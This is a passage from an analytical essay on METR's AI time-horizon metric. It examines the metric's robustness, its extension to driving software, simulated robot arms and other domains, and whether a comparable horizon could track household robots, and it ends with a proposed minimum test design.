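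The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

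But an error that grew with task length would distort the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the longest human times would be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has raised a related worry that errors in the time estimates for long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

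### Other kinds of task

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reported horizons calculated from nine existing benchmarks in other fields. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but they were growing at a similar rate.

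Much of this gap may come from inaccurate mouse clicks. OSWorld, the paper behind one of the two computer-use benchmarks, reports them in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after the AI had planned the right steps. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where an AI can read the structure of a web page as text, so inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation.

Kwa gave a more extreme example in January 2026, putting Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He mentioned the estimate in a single line to illustrate how much horizons differ between fields, so it is much weaker evidence than METR's software results.

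Two of METR's nine benchmarks involve physical movement. One is the record of Tesla's driving software on real roads, and the other is RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. METR had to use a different shortcut for each.

### Tesla's driving software

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, requires a person to supervise it. A disengagement occurs when that person takes over. METR took the average distance between disengagements from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR left out software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance into time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then treated an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

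This gives a mean time between failures, which METR multiplied by ln 2, about 0.69, to get a 50% horizon. The factor follows from assuming that the software is equally likely to fail at any moment. If the mean time between failures is *m* minutes and a drive of *t* minutes is divided into *n* short stretches, the chance of a failure in each stretch is about *t*/(*mn*). The chance of completing the drive without a failure is then about (1 − *t*/(*mn*))ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−*t*/*m*), which equals one half when *t* = *m* ln 2.

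If drivers took over once every 60 minutes on average, the horizon would be about 42 minutes. The chance of driving the full hour without a disengagement would be only 37%, because a few very long drives raise the average. At METR's assumed speeds, 100 miles split evenly between city and highway would take two and a half hours, so a car that averaged 100 miles between disengagements would have a horizon of about 1 hour 44 minutes.

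METR found that the driving horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow about 3.5-fold in three years. METR thought at the time that software horizons might be doubling every four months, which would mean about 500-fold growth over the same period.

The driving figure is based on Tesla data and is a poor measure of self-driving cars in general. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. Tesla's drivers may also use the software only where they expect it to work well. If they try it on harder roads as it improves, the average distance between disengagements will understate its progress. Drivers may also take over out of caution when they didn't need to.

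A more basic difficulty is that an hour of driving may not be one long task. METR says that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. It wants its long tasks to be coherent pieces of work, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. With a constant failure rate, the sixtieth minute of a drive is as hard as the first, so the driving horizon measures how long the software can keep doing much the same thing. METR notes that the mean time between failures is already a valid measure for self-driving, and multiplying it by ln 2 adds no information about how hard the drives were.

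Assuming a constant failure rate also changes the horizons for higher success rates. The 80% horizon is then always about 32% of the 50% horizon, compared with about 20% in the invented software example. Neither ratio holds in every field, so a 50% horizon alone is a poor guide to how long an AI can work at 80% or 99% reliability.

### The simulated robot arm

METR had no record of how long people take on RLBench tasks, so it assumed that human time equalled the length of the demonstrations supplied with the 18 tasks used for evaluation. But a demonstration shows how long the robot arm takes to move through a task, and a person using their own hands could be much faster. If every demonstration took three times as long as a person would, every horizon would be three times too long. As in software, the growth rate would be unaffected, but only if the ratio were about the same for short and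 long tasks.

METR also had only the robots' overall scores from the public leaderboard, not their success rates on individual tasks. One overall score can't determine both *a* and *b*, so METR assumed that *b* was about 0.6, its average value on the software tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

The horizon depends heavily on that assumption, as an invented example shows. If every demonstration lasted ten seconds and a model succeeded 80% of the time, the log-odds of success would be 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, the model's horizon would be 2.3 doublings above ten seconds, or about 50 seconds. If the true slope were 1.2, the horizon would be 22 seconds, and if it were 0.25, nearly eight minutes. Tasks of different lengths would help to estimate the slope only if the leaderboard listed separate scores for them.

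METR gives no horizon or doubling time for RLBench in its text, although it gives both for the other main groups of tasks. Its general conclusion that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any field it examined presumably includes RLBench. METR put individual results for RLBench and three other benchmarks at the top of its list of further work, because it needed them to check whether longer tasks were harder. Until someone does that check, the RLBench result is weak evidence of how quickly robots are improving, and it would still be limited afterwards because the robot arm is simulated.

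### When longer tasks are not harder

The calculation can produce a horizon even when human time is barely related to difficulty. METR tried using a video's length as the human time for questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths were one and 45 minutes, the slope would be only about 0.14. Extending such a shallow line would put the 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, and a small change in either score would move it by hours.

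METR suspects that length matters so little because a question about a long video usually needs no more steps than one about a short video. A person can also skip through an hour of footage in much less than an hour. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of each video. The model's success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points each time the relevant footage doubled, and the data were consistent with no fall.

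METR therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if the slope *b* is below 0.25 for more than half of the models tested on it. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. The rule requires results for individual tasks or groups of tasks, so METR could not apply it to RLBench.

On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, price didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do a job either, even though expensive jobs presumably take people longer. METR could not explain the result.

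Even on METR's software tasks, where human time is a good predictor of difficulty overall, Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts very little for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which is also about how long many household chores take. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AIs, and let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat in that range. An AI whose horizon went from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

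Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did, by all 12 of their measures. It changed the horizon estimates most for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's original confidence intervals. It barely changed the estimates for the strongest AIs, and the two don't dispute the exponential trend. But they see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours METR's data covered.

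### Five questions for any time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist for deciding whether a horizon measures what people take it to measure. It applies to any scale on which someone might rank tasks, such as human time or price:

1. Do the tasks represent real work, so that an AI that solves them has the ability people care about?
2. Do one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability predict success well, or would more numbers do much better?
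3. Does the scale have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks and captures what the testers want, and have they measured it well?
4. Does a task's place on the scale predict how difficult it is for AIs?
5. Does an equal step on the scale mean an equal increase in difficulty everywhere?

Nguyen and Fithian assume the answers to the first three questions are yes for METR's software tasks and test only the last two. They find that the answer is yes for prediction, except in the flat stretch, and no for equal steps.

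METR reports that AIs do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when a person judges the work as a whole instead of an automatic scorer. This suggests that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. The human completion times are also imperfect, because 29% of them are expert estimates rather than valid timed attempts, and because METR's professionals lack the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. METR says a two-hour task is best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

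A scale can fail the test of equal steps and still rank AIs well. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each AI without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to measure software ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Nguyen and Fithian name robotics as a field where a well-chosen scale could help the public follow progress, but they warn that the best scale may not be how long tasks take humans.

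## Whether a time horizon for household robots is feasible

Milestone dates show the order in which robots managed household tasks, but not how fast they improved. A robot folded unfamiliar towels in 2010, another folded a single T-shirt quickly in 2022, and Memo folded varied clothes in unseen homes in 2026. The first step took 12 years and the second took four, so progress sped up only if the second step was more than a third as large as the first. Nobody can check that, because there is no unit for the distance between milestones. Even the order can mislead, since a robot completed Holson's gold-medal door task while the supposedly easier silver-medal one was still unclaimed.

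With a time horizon, researchers could measure robot progress in doublings. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one for household robots based on physical tests. The closest are Kwa's one-line estimate of two minutes for making coffee and METR's calculation for a simulated arm. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from the group Grid Robotics, recommends measuring robots' work by how long a skilled person would need to do it, as METR does for software. It also recommends reporting the robot's own time and any human help separately.

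Measuring how long people take is easier for household tasks than for software tasks. METR needs professionals to spend days on its longest tasks, and the professionals often fail. Almost any adult can load a dishwasher, and timing someone doing it takes a few minutes.

### Whether longer chores are harder

A time horizon requires that tasks that take people longer are also harder for robots, and this doesn't seem to hold across different kinds of chore. Physical Intelligence's robot took 66 seconds to open a lock with a key, about five times the roughly 13 seconds a person needs. Robots still can't do this reliably with new locks, yet one has folded towels through an 18-hour shift. Using a key is hard for robots because it requires precision, but people can make precise movements very quickly.

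A task's difficulty may not be a single quantity. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned several robot models on the same 100 demonstrations of each task and tested them on the same type of arm. One model opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. Another put the marker in its holder 88% of the time but never opened the drawer. Both tasks take a person a few seconds. A scale that gives each task one difficulty, in minutes or any other unit, can't explain both results. An index can average out these differences between models, but only if it includes many tasks.

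The assumption holds much better when tasks require the same skill and differ only in length. *LADDER* (2026), a simulation benchmark, tests this with instructions to move between one and ten objects. A longer task keeps all the moves of a shorter one in the same scene and adds more. The objects stay the same size, so each one is no harder to grasp.

A robot model given the whole instruction succeeded 85.4% of the time on tasks with one move, 26.9% of the time on tasks with two, and never on tasks with five. If it had made independent mistakes at the same rate on each move, it would have succeeded about 73% of the time with two moves and 45% with five. The model was evidently failing to follow the longer instructions as well as dropping objects.

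Adding a vision-language model to split up the instruction and check each move helped a lot. Success was then 80.2% with one move, 58.4% with two and 8.3% with five. The log-odds of success fell by about 1.1 from one move to two, and by about 2 per doubling from two moves to five. METR's average for software is a fall of about 0.6 per doubling, so success dropped more steeply with length here. This system's 50% horizon would be a little over two moves.

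*LADDER* tests only picking things up and putting them down, and its simulated world pauses while the AI computes. But its tests on physical robots support the same conclusion. On one real arm, the model without a planner scored 66.7% on tasks with a single move and 1.2% on tasks with several.

### What 99.1% means in minutes

Sunday's laundry evaluation shows how much a horizon depends on the choice of task. If a robot folds each garment with probability *p* and its failures are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. This equals one half when

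*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

Memo folded 778 of 785 garments, which gives an *n* of about 77. If a person needs 20 seconds to find, fold and stack a garment, 77 garments would take them about 26 minutes. Memo would need about three hours at its average speed.

The 20 seconds per garment is an assumption, and at ten seconds the horizon would be 13 minutes. Seven failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.4% to 1.8%, so the horizon could be anywhere from 12 minutes to about an hour. For an 80% chance of no failure, the horizon falls to 25 garments, or eight minutes, and for a 99% chance it falls to a single garment.

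The table applies the same calculation to other robots from 2025 and 2026. The calculations use an assumed human time of 20 seconds per item, except for the key (13 seconds) and the napkins (about a minute each, based on Dyna's stated speed). Physical Intelligence did not publish a separate success rate for the key, so the first row uses the company's average for Holson's tasks.

| Robot and task | Success rate | Items in a row at a 50% chance | Horizon in human time |
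|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, opening a lock | 52% | 1 | About 13 seconds |
| Memo, counting only five-star folds | 73.1% | 2 | 44 seconds |
| Physical Intelligence, jeans and other harder clothes | 75% | 2 | 48 seconds |
| Memo, any garment folded and stacked | 99.1% | 77 | 26 minutes |
| Gobano, white towels | 99.5% | 138 | 46 minutes |
| Dyna, napkins | 99.4% | 115 | About 2 hours |

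The longest horizon is more than 500 times the shortest. At the old software rate of one doubling every seven months, that difference would represent over five years of progress, yet these robots appeared within about a year of each other. The result would depend mostly on which tasks were chosen.

Some of the differences in time horizon have little to do with the robots. Requiring five-star folds cuts Memo's horizon from 26 minutes to 44 seconds, even though the robot, homes and clothes are the same. Dyna's robot gets a longer horizon than Gobano's despite failing slightly more often, because a person apparently takes longer to fold a napkin than a towel. If Dyna compared its robot with an unusually slow worker, its robot's horizon is too long.

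### Repeating a short task and completing a long one

Folding 77 garments in a row, like driving for an hour, is a series of short tasks rather than one long one, because a badly folded shirt has no effect on the next. The horizon only restates the 99.1% success rate. "One failure in every 112 garments" is clearer and doesn't require timing the robot.

Cleaning the kitchen after dinner is a better example of a coherent long chore. The robot has to clear the counter before wiping it and notice that the dishwasher is too full for the large pan. A mistake in the second minute can ruin the work done in the twentieth. A robot could succeed at each movement 99% of the time and still be unable to finish the job.

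METR cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that if a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, the chance of success should fall exponentially with the number of steps, as it does with the number of garments. Success rates in *LADDER* fell faster than that. A horizon estimated from repeated short tasks would therefore have been too long, at least for the systems *LADDER* tested.

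The long tasks in a household index therefore have to be real chores, tested from start to finish. It would also help to include several lengths of the same chore, such as washing one mug, emptying the sink and cleaning the whole kitchen. Testers could then see whether a robot failed because the chore was long or because it couldn't wash a mug.

### Different bodies

METR can give every AI the same software tasks, but some robots physically can't do some chores. A fixed arm can't carry a basket to the bedroom, and Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve. Longer chores are also more likely to involve several rooms. If most of the long tasks need wheels or legs, a fixed arm will appear to have a short horizon even if its model plans well.

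The best model also depends on the robot it controls. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests without fine-tuning, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on one type of arm, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on two others. Results can also depend on the physical setup. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark on a physical arm, found that moving the camera and the container to different sides changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

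The simplest solution is to measure the horizon of the complete system, meaning a particular robot with a particular model and set of cameras. This would help a family decide which robot to buy, but it would be less useful to researchers who want to know whether the models are improving, because a better gripper could lengthen the horizon even if the model stayed the same.

### Trials and resets

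Doing enough runs takes a lot of resources but is now feasible. Arkhangelskiy calculated that measuring one success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 runs. He also reviewed 13 robotics papers. They typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition, and none gave confidence intervals.

Nguyen and colleagues made 5,699 comparisons of two models in 41 days. Each comparison took two runs and there were at most 30 operators, so each operator averaged at least nine runs a day, in addition to the fine-tuning tests. The team now has more than 100 robots in five countries and has promised 10,000 free hours of testing to academic laboratories and partners.

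Choosing comparisons carefully can reduce the number of runs needed. Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on the pairs of models whose order was least certain and reached about 90% agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons. Choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000. Sharing the work among institutions also helps. *RoboArena* (2025) collected 612 comparisons at seven institutions from evaluators who didn't know which models they were testing, and its rankings agreed better with exhaustive testing than those from conventional tests at one site did.

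Remote testing could cut costs further. ManipulationNet is a set of standard robot tasks described by NIST, the US standards institute. Teams film their own robots doing the tasks, an AI scores the videos, and experts check the scores. Simulation can also help select models for physical tests. NVIDIA reports that rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with those on RoboArena.

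Most of these savings apply to rankings, but a time horizon requires actual success rates, which don't carry over well from simulation to real robots. *LADDER*'s robot model completed 85.4% of single moves in simulation but 66.7% on a real arm.

Resets are especially laborious in homes. To test pan-washing ten times, a tester has to grease the pan ten times. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes an apartment that Meta built to test robots that fetch household objects. About 60 teams entered a simulated version of the test, but the organizers tested only three in the real apartment, and only briefly.

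A time horizon doesn't require the same mess in every run. Runs in one home, such as Memo's folds in a single bedroom, are not independent, so testing in another home would improve an index more than perfectly resetting the first.

### Training before the test and help during it

METR gives an AI only written instructions, and most robots would fail a household test if that were all they got. None of the four public models in Arkhangelskiy's test could move objects between two bins until he had fine-tuned them on 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of data. When Nguyen and colleagues tested robots without fine-tuning, the robots completed only 30.7% of the tasks that operators rated easiest. A 50% horizon for those systems would be shorter than the shortest task, so testers couldn't measure it.

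Allowing fine-tuning makes the horizon measurable but changes its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's rank before fine-tuning poorly predicted its rank afterwards, on all three types of arm they used in both tests. An index would therefore need two horizons, one for chores the developers had prepared for and one for chores they had not. Software agents have the same problem to a lesser degree, since their developers can train them on tasks resembling METR's.

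Testers also have to decide how to treat human help. The simplest rule counts any intervention as a failure, but used alone it can overstate a robot's time horizon. Memo's autumn trial had 121 missions of about 15 garments each. If operators took over in three to nine of those missions, and all the others counted as successes, Memo's horizon would be between 45 minutes and two and a half hours. Counting garments left unfolded gave 26 minutes, so testers who use the intervention rule also have to check the finished work.

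### Speed

METR's time horizon doesn't account for how long the AI takes to do a task. Household robots can be so slow that they fail at tasks that depend on timing. A robot can fold a shirt slowly and still succeed, but if it takes too long to get an egg out of a hot pan, the egg will burn.

Arkhangelskiy has the best method for including speed. For each model, he plots the share of items it moved within any given time, counting dropped or lost items as never finished. The curve's final height shows the model's reliability, and its steepness shows the speed. When failures count as the full four minutes allowed, the two best models averaged about 77 seconds per item, compared with 10.5 seconds for people controlling the same arm.

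That comparison is a fair test of the model, because the person is operating the same slow arm and clumsy gripper. But Arkhangelskiy also gives a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, presumably for a person using their own hands. The robot is therefore about seven times slower than the remote operator and nearly 30 times slower than this second pace. An index has to use one baseline, and for a household the person's own hands are the better choice, because that is how people would otherwise do their laundry.

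Reducing the curves to one number can also change how the models rank. ACT ranked third of four on average throughput but first on the chance of finishing an item before the human operator. It was often quick but lost more items.

*RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the delay comes from computing. It set 60 simulated tasks with time limits, such as pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a warning, and kept the clock running while the model computed. People controlling the robot finished on time in 96% of attempts, while the best of the trained models did so in 8.3%. Agents built on general-purpose models reached up to 19.0% when the clock was paused while they computed, but at most 8.2% when it kept running. The time limits came from published standards and a scripted controller rather than from timing people, so the tasks can't supply the human times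 that a time horizon needs.

In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026), human operators scored 85.4% on a similar set of tasks and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored zero. The agent's score rose to 46.1% when the testers counted only a hundredth of its computing time, so faster computers would close about half of the gap with the human operators. The rest comes from the robot's decisions and movements.

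Robots are not always slow. *RL-100* (2025) reports that a robot trained by trial and error to push a block into place succeeded 20 times in the time an expert operator took to succeed 17 times. The expert was controlling the robot rather than using their hands, and the robot had practiced that one task. By contrast, in an experiment cited in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, general-purpose AI agents controlling a real arm took about 30 minutes on tasks that a person does in 20 seconds.

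A household index could handle speed with a cutoff, such as the ten times human time that Holson and Epoch AI both use. But a cutoff makes the result very sensitive to the human baseline. If a person needs 20 seconds per garment, Memo has 200 seconds and usually finishes in time. If a person needs ten seconds, Memo has 100, and more than half of its folds are too late. That ten-second difference would cut Memo's horizon from many minutes to less than the time needed to fold one garment. Testers should therefore also publish the full time curves so readers can apply a different cutoff.

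### Scales other than human time

Nguyen and Fithian warn that human time may not be the best scale for robots, and the method they used on software could test this. Testers would estimate each chore's difficulty from several robots' results, plot it against human time and other properties of the chores, and see which property predicts it best.

Given the *LADDER* results, the number of steps is a good candidate for measuring task difficulty, and precision is another. In ManipulationNet, robots put a peg into progressively smaller holes, so testers could express a robot's ability as the tightest fit it manages half the time. Unlike human time, this measure would reflect why the key task is hard, but it would be useless for laundry.

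People's judgment of difficulty may work better than either. Operators in the test by Nguyen and colleagues rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. Robots completed 30.7% of the tasks rated 1 to 4 and only 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. No one has shown as strong a relationship between robots' success on household tasks and the time those tasks take people. However, the operators rated the tasks as part of an evaluation in which they watched two models attempt each one, so they may have given some tasks a 9 because both models had just failed. Researchers could check this by collecting ratings before the robots attempt the tasks.

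It is also possible to do without such a scale and publish only an ability score. Nguyen and colleagues calculate theirs with a standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *β*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *θ* is the system's ability and *β* is the task's difficulty. They convert ability into points like those used to rate chess players, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one robot succeeds at a task half the time, a robot 400 points stronger would succeed at it 91% of the time.

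Such a score would let testers combine chores of any length, and it would give milestone dates a unit, which they now lack. But few people know what an extra 100 points would mean in their kitchen. Scores from different years are also comparable only if some of the tasks stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues used a new task for every comparison, so their difficulty estimates depend heavily on the operators' ratings. The drawer and the marker are a problem for this score too, because it assumes that each task is equally difficult for every robot.

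The remaining option is to give up on a single number. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends a profile of separate results, much like the separate reviews behind the stages that Rivière and Denain assigned. For household robots, three curves would cover most of what people want to know:

- **Reliability:** the share of attempts finished correctly within any given time.
- **Scope:** the share of unseen homes in which the robot reaches any given success rate.
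- **Adaptation cost:** the success rate after any given number of demonstrations.

These curves would be more useful than a horizon to someone buying a robot. They would show, for example, whether Memo's failures were spread evenly across homes or concentrated in a few. They are worse than a horizon for tracking progress over many years, because one curve can improve while another gets worse. Newspapers would also probably report whichever curve changed most.

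### A minimum design

A small first version could use 60 chores in four groups of 15, with human times of about 15 seconds, one minute, four minutes and 16 minutes per chore. Each group would include cloth, tools, appliances, tidying and fine work, so that the long chores were not all of one kind. Some chores would be longer versions of others. Three people who don't live in the test homes would each do every chore by hand, which would take them about 16 hours combined.

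The tester would draw 20 unseen homes at random, and each robot would attempt 15 chores in each home. That gives 300 runs, with each of the 60 chores attempted once in five different homes. Developers would know 30 of the chores in advance and see the other 30 only on the day, and each half would get its own horizon. Developers could not collect data in the homes. A run would count as a failure if a person intervened or the robot took more than ten times as long as a human. Someone who didn't know which company had built the robot would grade the finished work.

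The 300 runs contain about 27 hours of human work. A robot that was five times slower would need 133 hours, and one that always used all the time allowed would need 266. Restoring the home would add 75 hours if it took 15 minutes per run. The total is about 210 to 340 hours per robot, or seven to eleven weeks of six-hour days, five days a week.

Estimating the chores' difficulty requires several robots. With four, the test would take between 800 and 1,400 hours, a small part of the 10,000 hours that Nguyen and colleagues have offered. Adding 15 chores of about an hour each would take another 400 to 800 hours per robot, so it would make sense to wait to add them until robots succeed fairly often at 16-minute chores.

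If the five attempts at a chore nearly always had the same result, they would give about as much information as one, and the horizon would be uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. The separate horizons for known and unknown chores would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. These estimates assume that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of chore length, as in software, and that the horizon is near the middle of the range of chore lengths.

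That would be enough to detect fast progress. A robot horizon that doubled every seven months would grow by 1.7 doublings in a year, slightly more than the uncertainty in the difference between two yearly results. If it doubled only every 20 months, the rate METR found for Tesla's driving software, the change would take more than two years to detect.

A 99% horizon matters more to a family but is harder to measure. METR (2026) considers roughly 300 tasks necessary for each range of human times, so the four ranges would take 1,200 chores and at least 4,000 hours per robot.

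Before publishing a horizon, the testers should check whether how long the chores take people predicted the robots' results. If the slope was below METR's cutoff of 0.25 for most robots, they would publish the ability scores and the three curves without a horizon, which would be uncertain by a factor of more than four at that slope. The evidence from keys, laundry and drawers suggests that a varied list of chores could well fail this check, while a set of longer and shorter versions of the same chores would probably pass.
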